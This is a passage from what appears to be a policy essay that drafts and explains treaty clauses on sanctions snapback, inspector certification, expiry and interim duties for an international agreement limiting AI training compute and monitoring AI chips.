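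> 5. (a) The finding revives the embargo on AI chips and the equipment for making them. (b) If the breach continues for thirty days after the finding, the asset freeze also returns. (c) The finding does not revive any permission to seize or destroy property or to use force. Such action needs a new decision and must comply with the UN Charter.

Partial revival leaves the members something to threaten after the first step, which the all-or-nothing Iranian clause did not. But a determined government could ignore the shutdown and complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP before anyone could lawfully stop it by force. That risk is tolerable as long as models trained with that much compute are not especially dangerous. If better algorithms made them dangerous, the members should lower the limit or arrange to vote on force within hours, rather than let each government decide for itself.

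> 6. The measures stop when the inspectorate certifies that the state has placed the undeclared chips under monitoring and accounted for every model trained on them. The inspectorate answers a request for certification within fourteen days. If it has had full access and does not answer in that time, the measures pause until it does.

The state knows what it has to do and cannot lose its case because officials are slow. The access condition stops it from hiding evidence and then benefiting when the inspectors report nothing. "Accounted for" is deliberately weaker than "deleted" because no inspector could certify deletion.

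> 7. Revived measures expire after six months unless seven members, without a veto, vote to renew them. The suspended authorisation expires after five years without a finding of breach. An unresolved complaint extends either period until the inspectorate has reported and any vote on its report has taken place.

The renewal rule applies Caron's idea and limits the harm from a mistake. The last sentence avoids the rush that the expiry of resolution 2231 caused in 2025. A hostile member might file a complaint in the final week just to prolong the threat, but paragraph 4 would limit the extension to a few days.

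> 8. While the authorisation is suspended, the state does not train above the agreed limits, move or destroy AI chips without inspectors present, interfere with monitoring equipment, or copy any model it trained in the earlier breach. The other members do not attack or sabotage the site. A notice of withdrawal does not release any member from these duties while a complaint is unresolved.

These duties preserve the evidence and keep the return to compliance possible. The ban on sabotage matters because a member that doubts the inspectors may prefer to damage the site secretly, and the inspectors could then lose access just when they need it. The sentence on withdrawal prevents a state from answering a complaint by leaving. It matters more if the agreement adopts Finke's four-month notice period, which Finke places at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos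 and Allison Nau studied. In four months the 10,000 chips could perform more than 4 × 10^25 operations, so the duty to keep them switched off must continue after the government gives notice.
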